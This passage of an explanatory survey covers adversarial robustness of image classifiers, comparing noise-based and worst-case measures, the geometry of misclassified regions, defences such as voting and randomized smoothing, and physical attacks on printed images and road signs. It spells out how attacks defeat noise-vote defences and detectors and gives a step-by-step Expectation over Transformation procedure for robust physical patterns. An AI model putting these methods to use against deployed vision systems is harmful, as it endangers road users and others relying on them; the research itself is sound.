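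Larger networks can have less misclassified volume without being any harder to attack. PRBench includes ViT-L, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters that was pretrained on other images, then trained on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, it classifies 99.30% of randomly changed images correctly. Its error rate in noise is less than a third of the ResNet-18's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is also 0.0%.

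### What different kinds of training change

Zhang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 in several other ways. Noise training adds a random change to each training image. A variant called CVaR draws 20 random changes and concentrates on those with the highest loss. PGD adversarial training uses projected gradient descent to find an adversarial example for each image, and trains the network to label it correctly. AT-PR generates five such examples and trains on the one in the largest neighbourhood made up entirely of errors, in a direct attempt to remove large misclassified regions.

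| Training | Clean accuracy | Label kept in noise, radius 0.03 | Label kept in noise, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |

Noise training cuts the misclassified volume at radius 0.03 by almost two thirds, from 2.36% to 0.88%, but doesn't change accuracy under attack. Under the half-space formula, an image whose error rate falls by that amount has its nearest error only about 20% farther away. If the attack's perturbation limit was already well above the original distance, the attack can still reach that error. Noise training removes many of the errors that noise commonly produces, but it doesn't specifically target the few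 directions in which the boundary is closest, as adversarial training does.

The PGD-trained network is only half a percentage point more robust to noise than the noise-trained network, but its accuracy under attack is 46 points higher. Testing the two networks on small random changes would therefore show almost no difference between them.

Even the PGD-trained network is far more robust to noise than to attack. AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for about 45% of the images the network classifies correctly. Only about 2% of the correctly classified images get the right label in fewer than 99% of their noisy copies. So at least 42% of the correctly classified images meet the 99% threshold under noise but are misclassified under attack.

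A tester can also easily overestimate a network's robustness, because weaker attacks can miss many nearby errors. The CVaR network's accuracy is 41.79% against a ten-step gradient attack, 33.45% against a twenty-step version, and 0.0% against a different attack by Carlini and Wagner.

AT-PR's focus on large regions brought little benefit. Its robustness to noise is the highest in the table, but only 0.05 percentage points above that of PGD training, and each pass over the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training. Another variant, KL-PGD, changes only how the training attack measures the model's mistakes. It reached 99.63% robustness to noise and 44.77% under AutoAttack, with a higher clean accuracy of 87.55%, and took 27 seconds per pass.

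Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training generally provides robustness to noise "for free", and cautiously suggested that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise alone. Their own figures give a reason to doubt this, because their noise measure excludes images that the network misclassifies without noise, and the PGD-trained network misclassifies 16% of them. If those images count as failures, that network correctly classifies roughly 84% of all test images in noise of radius 0.03, compared with 93% for both the noise-trained network and the ordinary one. Adversarial training overtakes uniform noise training only somewhere between radius 0.08 and 0.10. Even at 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise roughly matches the adversarially trained one, with both at about 80%.

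The gap is wider on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a larger network, ResNet-34, had a clean accuracy of 66.84% after uniform noise training and 51.61% after PGD training. PRBench still gives the PGD-trained network the higher score for robustness to noise, 99.46% against 97.90%. For a camera that only has to cope with mild random noise, the noise-trained network would be the better choice. The score leaves out images that the network misclassified before any noise was added, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of the noise, but it means the score doesn't predict how often a deployed system will be right.

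### Average case or worst case

Webb and colleagues base their argument for measuring the probability of failure on acceptable risk. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Such a network will probably make some errors and be too large to verify formally. The manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy, and knowing how often it fails helps with that decision.

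PRBench offers some support for this. The ordinary ResNet-18, the noise-trained one and ViT-L all score 0.0% under attack, but their error rates in noise are 2.36%, 0.88% and 0.70%. If the only threat is random noise, the worst-case score doesn't show a real difference between the models.

An error rate of one in a million is reassuring if the changes to an input come from sensor noise, but much less so if they come from an attacker who uses the model's gradient to find errors instead of sampling at random. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies its measure to natural noise and to unsophisticated attackers who try random changes by brute force, and leaves carefully optimised attacks to worst-case measures.

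The two sides disagree more about where changes to the input come from than about the mathematics. A deployed system may face both accidental changes and attackers who search for inputs it misclassifies.

#### When nobody knows the noise

Even for accidental changes, someone has to choose the distribution. Most studies use uniform or Gaussian noise because it is convenient, and Wang and colleagues object that testers rarely know the real one. Their alternative is to define a set of plausible distributions and report the lowest robustness that any of them gives. For a given perturbation budget, they prove that

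worst-case robustness ≤ their measure ≤ ordinary probabilistic robustness

In the two-pixel square, robustness depends heavily on which noise distributions the set contains. The central image is 0.01 from the centre of a disc of errors of radius 0.001, and its robustness is 99.97% under uniform noise of up to 0.05. If the set contains every Gaussian distribution that is centred on the image and equally strong in both pixels, the worst one has a standard deviation of about 0.007 and hits the disc roughly 0.4% of the time, so robustness drops to 99.6%. If the set contains every possible distribution, one of them always moves the image into the disc, so robustness is zero. The measure is then identical to worst-case robustness, as Wang and colleagues also prove.

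For real networks, they train a mixture of several Gaussian distributions to make the classifier fail as often as possible, and in one version the mixture can adapt to each image. In experiments with four network designs on three image collections, this gave lower robustness than the usual noise distributions. The measured robustness is still an upper limit on the true minimum, because some distribution outside the mixture family might be worse. A distribution that adapts to each image, with its centre shifted towards an error, also behaves more like an attacker than like a faulty sensor, so a tester concerned about sensors needs a physical reason to include it.

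#### Blurred slides and uneven lighting

Tests with pixel noise can badly understate how often ordinary image changes cause errors. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks that sort microscope images of colorectal tissue into nine classes. They used changes that a microscope or camera might cause, rather than independent noise in each pixel. The ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68%, but its probabilistic robustness was only 40.20% under motion blur, 66.03% under defocus, and 62.84% and 76.83% under the two brightness changes. The larger ResNet-50 did better under defocus (72.32%) but about the same under motion blur (40.74%).

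These error rates are in a different range from the few percent that small pixel noise causes on CIFAR-10, although the images and networks also differ. Blur changes many pixels together in a structured way, so a uniform draw from the perturbation budget would almost never produce it. The usual noise test may therefore miss the misclassified regions that matter in a clinic.

The study concludes that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness. It included no adversarial attacks, so this conclusion rests on the argument that accidental image changes are more representative of medical use than attacks are. It also doesn't report how strong the blur and brightness changes were, so a hospital can't tell whether the 40% figure applies to ordinary use or to a badly faulty microscope.

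#### Using the average as a measure of security

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, go further and treat a higher probabilistic robustness as greater security. They derive a lower bound on it and train networks to raise that bound. The bound contains several terms from information theory, but most of them cancel, leaving

robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss in noise) / (smallest loss of any error)

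With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 in Gaussian noise would therefore guarantee an error rate of at most about 10% in that noise. Lowering the average loss strengthens this guarantee, and ordinary noise training also aims to lower it.

In practice, their method estimates this average from adversarial examples, and gives less weight to those with a higher loss. Suppose the loss on three adversarial examples is 1, 2 and 4. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, they receive about 70%, 26% and 4% of the weight. The paper says this stops extreme cases from dominating the training, and reports that it consistently improves robustness to noise. But an attacker who searches for adversarial examples would want the one with a loss of 4. Training that gives it so little weight may well improve the average,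 but that is weak evidence of security against an attacker who doesn't pick changes at random.

#### Systems that add their own noise

The volume of misclassified regions can matter against an attacker who searches for them if the system adds noise to each image before classifying it. The attacker then has to find a point where enough of the neighbourhood is misclassified for the attack to survive the noise. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, adding Gaussian noise both in training and in use. Under an l∞ attack with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 25.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.5%.

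PRBench's noise-trained ResNet-18 classified images without added noise, and its accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0.0%. The networks and attacks differ, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison, but adding noise during classification does make the attack harder, partly just because it disrupts the attacker's gradients. When Stalder and colleagues used an attack designed for randomised systems, the accuracy of their noisy network fell to 12.0%, well below what the weaker attack suggested but still well above the 0.2% of the network without noise.

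## Experiments on the shape and stability of adversarial regions

Sampling around a correctly classified image estimates how likely a random change is to cause an error. Researchers have also sampled around adversarial images to learn how far the misclassified region extends around them.

### Noise around an adversarial image

Tabacof and Valle tested logistic regression (a linear model) and a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a 2013 network, on ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they paired 125 correctly labelled images with adversarial versions. For ImageNet, they took five photographs from each of five classes and altered each photograph towards five wrong labels. For MNIST, they picked 125 digits at random and altered each towards one wrong label. An optimizer searched for the smallest distortion that produced the chosen label, so the adversarial images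 probably lie only just inside the region that the classifier assigns to that label.

The researchers then added Gaussian noise to both images in a pair, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the labels. At level 1, the noise had the same variance as the pixel values of that pair's distortion, and the levels ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that variance.

Noise had to be considerably stronger than the original distortion to push the adversarial images completely out of their regions, especially for OverFeat. The original images were even more stable. Weak noise returned more of the linear classifier's adversarial digits to the correct label than the convolutional network's, but very strong noise left more of them adversarial.

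Individual images varied widely around these averages, with some adversarial images keeping their label through strong noise while others lost it under very weak noise. When the noise had the same variance as the distortion, nearly every OverFeat image either kept its label in all 100 copies or lost it in all 100. OverFeat's images were less stable under noise that matched the distortion's distribution of pixel values, which included more extreme changes than Gaussian noise.

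An adversarial image's survival under noise stronger than the distortion is only limited evidence that its region is large. OverFeat's input has 146,523 dimensions, so noise of the same length as the distortion typically moves an image only about 1/383 of that length in any one direction. An adversarial image past a flat boundary by just 1% of the distortion would therefore keep its wrong label in more than 99.9% of noisy copies. The experiment does count against isolated specks, because noise would push almost every copy out of a speck. But an image just inside a flat boundary should keep its label in at least half of its copies, so any adversarial image that lost its label in all 100 copies was probably in a region that was thin compared with the noise. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images, though not necessarily all, occupy relatively dense regions.

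### Counting independent directions

Random noise tests all directions at once. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, instead counted the orthogonal directions that lead from an image into the error set. Orthogonal directions are at right angles to each other, so moving along one makes no progress along the others.

Their method treats the model as locally linear. If a flat boundary lies at distance d and the attacker may move a distance ε, a straight move crosses the boundary when the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least d/ε. The squared cosines of a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so the number of directions that cross is at most

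k = (ε/d)², rounded down

With d = 1 and ε = 5, up to 25 orthogonal directions can cross the boundary. Halving ε reduces that maximum to six.

On MNIST, with an l2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial directions for a simple fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. An average of 24.87 of these directions also fooled a second, deeper network, so the paper estimates that the shared adversarial space has about 25 dimensions. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With convolutional networks, the counts fell to 15.18 directions on the first network and 2.24 that transferred to the second.

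The figure of 25 therefore describes one pair of networks at one perturbation budget, which was large. An l2 change of 5, spread evenly over a digit image, shifts every pixel by 18% of the brightness range. The count also doesn't measure how far the errors extend sideways from each direction.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also found a technical fault in the method used by Tramèr and colleagues, who reset any pixel that left the valid brightness range before testing an image. Resetting pixels changes the direction of the move. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this step on 100 digits, no pair of directions stayed exactly at right angles.

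Their own search kept every image within the valid range from the start. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the shortest change that caused an error, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, which gave 50 directions per image. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a change of l2 length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions was enough to cause an error on every image tested. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, changes of the same length reduced accuracy from 90.8% on clean images to 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth.

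Finding 50 nearby errors in 50 orthogonal directions suggests that the decision boundary bends around the image. A purely linear model with ten classes could not produce this result, because it has at most nine flat boundaries around any class. Once an exact search has used up the directions that lead to them, every remaining direction runs parallel to the boundaries. The result is better evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points than Goodfellow and colleagues' single line through a digit.

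Each set of 50 directions covers only 50 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the space between the directions was less uniform. Paiton and colleagues also tried random directions within each set and reported a boundary distance only if the boundary lay inside the valid brightness range. In some tests of the ordinary network, this was true of as few as 40% of the random directions. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of digits.

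### Why overlapping regions help transfer

If a model's errors begin at a boundary and continue beyond it, an attacker can make transfer more likely by moving farther than is needed to fool the first model. Tramèr and colleagues measured the extra distance required. Starting from a digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average l2 distance of 1.64. The boundary of a second, undefended network was on average 0.32 away from that point, and the boundary of a network with an early form of adversarial training was 0.63 away. In an average case, an attacker would therefore cross the boundaries of both the first network and the adversarially trained one by moving 2.27, and the attack in the experiment moved 5.

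The models' boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack. Along the line from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, a linear model's boundary was a distance of about 4 from the starting digit, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from the linear model's. The different models had apparently learned similar boundaries from the same data.

Adversarial examples can still fail to transfer between two vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST so that adversarial examples for a linear model did not fool a quadratic one, although both models could be attacked directly. The 2.24 transferable directions they found for convolutional networks also show that the overlap between two models' adversarial regions can be much smaller than either region.

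### How close the boundary is on every side

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions: 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 image and 1,568 for each digit. From an unaltered image, the boundary was usually far away. From an adversarial image made with the smallest possible change, it was very close in most directions, and the original class lay on the other side. (They also reset pixels to the valid range, so Paiton and colleagues object that their directions did not cover the space evenly.)

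Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, reduce this kind of measurement to one number per image, called its persistence. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to copies of the image and check whether at least 70% of them keep the classifier's label for the original, whether or not that label is correct. The persistence is the largest σ up to which this holds. They find it by repeatedly halving the interval between a noise level that passes and one that fails.

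| Network | Average persistence, original images | Average persistence, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| Largest convolutional network, MNIST | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units, MNIST | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Single layer, strongly regularized, MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |

The ImageNet figures cover one class, goldfinches. On VGG16, the adversarial images withstood less than a tenth as much noise as the originals. For the network in the last row, the adversarial images were far more stable than real digits. Training had held its weights close to zero, and fooling it took a distortion almost three times as large as fooling the big convolutional networks did.

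Persistence depends on where an attack stops as well as on the shape of the region. If the boundary is flat, persistence is about 1.9 times the image's distance from it, so an attack that stops just across the boundary will produce an unstable image. But Bell and colleagues followed the straight line from a goldfinch to its adversarial version and saw persistence drop sharply at the boundary, whereas with a flat boundary it would be about the same at equal distances on either side. They concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the original class, which leaves the adversarial image with less room.

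### Instability as a warning sign

If adversarial images are less stable than real ones, a defender could add noise to each input and treat a changed label as a warning. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, used the same idea to correct the label. Their system draws 1,000 random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. They made the cube as large as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary images, which meant shifts of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

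The vote worked very well against minimal changes. The strongest l2 attack of the time, by Carlini and Wagner, could make an ordinary network output any chosen label. The vote cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10, without reducing accuracy on clean images.

An attacker who knows about the vote can aim for a point deeper inside the wrong region instead of the nearest error. This requires somewhat more distortion, but most of the cube around the point then carries the wrong label too. Cao and Gong tested this with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that produces more confident wrong answers. It reached 100% success again with 70% more distortion on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. When any wrong label would do, the best l2 attack needed only about 17% more distortion than before on MNIST. Cao and Gong point out that the high-confidence attack changed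 some digits so much that a person could no longer read the original, so the success rates are somewhat inflated.

Warren He and colleagues designed an attack to defeat this defence. It searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify 20 points at once: the altered image and 19 copies of it, each shifted in a different fixed direction. They tested the attack on 100 images from each collection, with the defence taking a vote over 100 points.

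| Images | MNIST accuracy, single classification | MNIST accuracy, vote | CIFAR-10 accuracy, single classification | CIFAR-10 accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Smallest possible change | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| Change aimed deeper | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, aiming deeper into the misclassified region raised the typical change per pixel value from 0.8 to 1.1 brightness levels out of 255. On MNIST, the change roughly doubled and became visible, though the digits stayed readable. Combining the vote with adversarial training didn't help much, and accuracy was 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. In the slowest case, the attack took eight minutes per image on one graphics card.

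The regions were therefore deep enough to contain stable adversarial images. Minimal attacks had not produced such images because they make only the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification. The instability that defenders noticed came partly from how researchers made their test images.

Detectors had the same difficulty. He and colleagues trained a small network to recognise adversarial images from their distances to the decision boundary in many directions. When trained only on minimal changes, it missed 74.1% of adversarial digits that lay deeper past the boundary. Training on the deeper digits reduced the miss rate to 7.2%, but the detector also flagged 9.6% of ordinary digits as adversarial. It did better on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 1.2% missed and 3.6% false alarms, but collecting the distances took up to about 70 seconds per image. He and colleagues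 left open whether a new attack could imitate the boundary distances around a real image.

Attackers have found ways around other detectors of this kind. Bell and colleagues describe one by Roth and colleagues that measures how a model's scores change when noise pushes an adversarial image back towards its true class. Hosseini and colleagues evaded it with images that move towards an unrelated class instead. Carlini and Wagner had earlier tested ten detection methods against attackers who knew how each one worked. According to Cao and Gong's summary of that study, some detectors became ineffective, while others forced attackers to use larger distortions. A stability check can therefore make attacks harder, but tests against attackers who ignore it give little indication of how much harder.

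### A vote with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing also takes a vote over noisy copies, but it comes with a proof of how far an attacker must go to change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the proof its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each.
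2. Classify every copy with an ordinary model, preferably one trained on noisy images.
3. Return the most common label, or decline to answer if no label is clearly ahead.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.

If p is above one half, no change to the input shorter than R in l2 distance can alter the smoothed model's label, where

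R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the half-space formula again. The other labels together take up at most 1 − p of the noise distribution. In the worst case, they all lie on the far side of a flat plane, and an attacker must move the input to that plane for them to get half the votes. With σ = 0.25 and a 99% majority, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

A small pocket has almost no influence on this vote. If an adversarial image sits in a pocket that contains one in a thousand of its noisy copies, the pocket contributes 0.1% of the votes and the surroundings decide the label. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a copy a distance of 13.9 from the input, so nearly all the votes come from far outside any pocket of radius 1. Tabacof and Valle's distinction is therefore correct for a smoothed model, where isolated pockets do no harm and only errors on a substantial share of the noisy copies can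 change the label.

The guarantee ensures that the label stays the same, but the label may still be wrong. It also covers only l2 changes up to R, so an attacker with a larger budget can still search beyond that radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 change of 0.58 spread evenly over all pixel values alters each by about 2.7 brightness levels. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it alters each by less than half a level. The common l∞ budget of eight levels allows an l2 distance of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, three times the guaranteed radius.

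Raising σ increases R for a given majority, but heavier noise also makes the copies harder to classify. The number of copies also limits R, because p is estimated from a sample even when the vote is unanimous. If 100 copies agree, p is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 agree, the radius rises to 0.95. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to calculate their guarantees, which is far too slow for many products. Bell and colleagues also list heavy computation among the method's drawbacks, along with fundamental limits on what it can certify.

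Researchers report results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change within a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a separate image-generation model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. For the other 29% of images, the system could not guarantee a correct label against changes of this size, which are usually invisible.

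### Large regions with a very small volume

Tramèr and colleagues describe adversarial examples as forming a dense, high-dimensional space and also as occupying a negligible fraction of all possible inputs. Both descriptions can be true because the first is about how adversarial examples are arranged and the second is about how much of the input space they fill.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested projected gradient descent when it could use only k random dimensions out of n. For l2 attacks, success depended almost entirely on ε·√(k/n), where ε is the maximum perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, an attacker restricted to a random quarter of them needs a maximum twice as large to reach the same success rate. The factor is about 8 with 50 random dimensions and 55 with one. Paiton and colleagues' 50 directions led to nearby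 errors because an optimizer had chosen them, whereas 50 random directions would mostly run almost parallel to the decision boundary.

The formula is exact for a linear model, whose flat boundary shows the contrast most clearly. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as an image's distance to such a boundary carries the image across it only about once in 67 million tries. The same noise returns an adversarial image equally far past the boundary to the correct side just as rarely. The error set is the same half-space in both tests, but errors would seem vanishingly rare to someone sampling around the original image, and the error region would seem huge to someone sampling around the adversarial one.

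Real adversarial regions have less room than that. In Tabacof and Valle's experiment, the original images were more stable than their adversarial versions, and Bell and colleagues found the same on large networks. On CIFAR-10, however, He and colleagues needed only about a third more distortion to reach points that stayed misclassified under a vote. An attacker who has already found an error with a gradient needs only enough room around that error for the image to keep working if something disturbs it on the way to the model, not a large volume of errors around the original.

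## Experiments on printing, scanning and photographing adversarial inputs

Printing and photographing an image shifts its colours, blurs its edges, and moves or shrinks it slightly. Unlike random noise, these changes affect neighbouring pixels together. An adversarial example on paper or on a road sign keeps working only if its misclassified region extends far enough in the directions of these changes. Several groups tested this between 2016 and 2018. Their results conflicted, largely because only the later attacks accounted for the camera.

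### Scanned digits

In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) concluded that adversarial examples for text are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They considered a bank that reads cheque amounts with a digit classifier. They printed and scanned an image to see how it changed, then imitated the changes in software with a one-pixel shift, some noise, a slight blur, and a one-pixel crop followed by resizing.

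The test used three sets of 10,000 MNIST digits: one unaltered, one made with the fast gradient sign method, and one made with a variant that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after each kind of processing.

| Processing before classification | Unaltered digits | Fast gradient sign | Raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
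| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Crop and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Combined prediction from five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
| Conversion to black and white | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

Conversion to black and white works so well because nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit is already black or white. If an attack turns a black pixel dark grey, the conversion makes it black again. Graese and colleagues acknowledged that this step alone might not stop the noise from another published attack, but they expected the speck removal common in document scanning to clear up most of it.

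The other results depend on how the adversarial digits were made. For the fast gradient sign set, Graese and colleagues raised ε only until the label changed, so each digit probably lay just across the boundary, like the minimal changes that Cao and Gong's vote easily corrected. An attacker who expected a scanner could have raised ε further. The simulated scan was also less effective on photographs. When Graese and colleagues applied all four changes to 15,000 adversarial ImageNet images, the network labelled 63% correctly.

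They made an exception for inputs that never pass through a scanner or camera. Their examples were an attacker trying to get a picture past an image filter and an attacker trying to change the amount paid into their own bank account. A bank could still convert an uploaded file to black and white, but the attacker would control every pixel in it and could look for changes that survive the conversion.

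### Voting over video frames

Graese and colleagues made a similar argument about cars. A car's camera may capture a traffic sign hundreds of times, and a majority vote over the frames can absorb a few errors. They supposed that the classifier gets each frame right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and estimated the chance of 15 wrong frames out of 30 as

C(30, 15) · 0.1¹⁵

where C(30, 15), about 155 million, is the number of ways to choose 15 frames out of 30. The formula gives 1.55 in ten million, although the paper prints 1.55 in a million. It also omits the probability that the remaining frames are right, and the cases with more than 15 errors. The full binomial probability of 15 or more wrong frames is

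Σ C(30, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 15 to 30

which comes to about 3.6 in a hundred million. (Fifteen out of 30 is only a tie. The probability of a strict majority of wrong frames is about 3.7 in a billion.)

These corrections make the vote look even safer, but the assumption of independence matters far more. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all 30 frames are right or all are wrong, and the vote fails 10% of the time, almost three million times as often as with independent errors. In an intermediate case, the frames fall into three independent groups of ten, and each group is right or wrong as a whole. The vote then fails if at least two groups are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time.

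The shape of the misclassified region helps decide which of these cases is closest to the truth. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows and turns in the camera's view, so the frames trace a path through image space. If the path runs along the edge of the region, camera noise may push each frame into or out of it separately, making the errors nearly independent. If the region extends far in the directions along which size and angle change, the whole path can lie inside it, and every frame is wrong. If the region covers only a narrow range of distances, every approach may produce a short run of, say, three wrong frames, and the vote never fails.

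A vote also stops helping once more than half of the frames are wrong. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each frame, a majority of 30 frames will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested printed adversarial images on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They created the images with full knowledge of the model but made no allowance for the printer or camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop out the images.

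Their main measure was the destruction rate, which is the share of images that the model labels correctly again in the photograph, out of those it labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They compared the single-step fast gradient sign method with two iterative attacks, which take many small steps. One iterative attack moves the image away from the correct label, and the other moves it towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

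| Attack | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 levels | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Single step | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative, any wrong label | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |

With single-step changes of 16 levels, the model labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images correctly. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker could expect the model to get about two thirds of such images wrong. But the model also got 20.2% of the photographed clean images wrong, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate.

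The last column shows results for selected images, which the attack had caused to be mislabeled with at least 80% confidence before printing. An attacker would naturally pick these. They survived better than random images when made with the single-step method, but worse when made with the iterative attacks at 16 levels. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, which photography destroys. In tests with simulated changes, altering the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for less than 5% of both the single-step and the basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative examples.

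High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee stability, because an iterative attack can go far into a region in one direction while the region stays narrow in the direction that blur moves the image. Warren He and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each candidate against shifted copies of itself. The single-step changes were larger as well as coarser, because they moved every pixel by the full 16 levels and the iterative attacks didn't always do so, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of coarseness.

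The printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different model, though this was a demonstration and gave no success rate.

### Signs seen from a moving car

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that photographs taken straight on and close up don't represent what a car's camera records. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which must locate objects in a scene as well as label them. They printed original and altered versions of 100 stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At the shorter distance, YOLO detected 65% of the original prints and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At the longer distance it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had no visible effect. However, YOLO missed 72% of the original prints at that distance, so this result is weak evidence about detectors that work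 well.

Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack. In a smaller test with 30 signs, Lu and colleagues designed the changes to fool a road-sign classifier instead, but still used YOLO to detect the printed signs. The share of single-step adversarial prints that YOLO detected fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, while the share of unaltered prints fell only from 67% to 30%. They thought this was because the attack on the classifier had produced coarser patterns, which remain visible from farther away. They argued that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

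They then fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. On one approach, it labelled the sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the others. The researchers argued that a rolling majority vote would correct such short runs of errors.

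Lu and colleagues' attacks had all optimized a single fixed image, so there was no particular reason to expect the patterns to work at other distances. The researchers recognised this and asked, "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" If not, they wrote, there was a good chance that adversarial examples would turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact.

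### Optimizing over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that the answer was yes, at least for classifiers. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, looks for a change that works on average over a whole set of views. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotation, scaling, lighting and camera noise, and then solves

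maximize over x′:  E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ is the altered one, and y is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a transformation drawn at random from T, and E is the average over those draws. The first term favours patterns that the model labels y in many views. The second penalizes visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

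For a solid object, the search works like this:

1. Draw a batch of random views of the object. In the simulated experiments a batch held 40.
2. Render the object with its current surface pattern in each view, and run the classifier on every rendering.
3. Average the gradients over the batch, and adjust the pattern slightly in the direction that improves the objective.
4. Replace some or all of the views with new ones, and repeat.

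Suppose an attacker is choosing between two patterns and considers five viewpoints. The first pattern gets the desired label with probability 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each of the other four. The second gets it with probability 0.6 from all five. An ordinary attack on the front view picks the first. Maximizing the average of log P over all five views picks the second, which averages −0.51 compared with −3.69 for the first. This method favours inputs in regions that are stable under the transformations the attacker expects.

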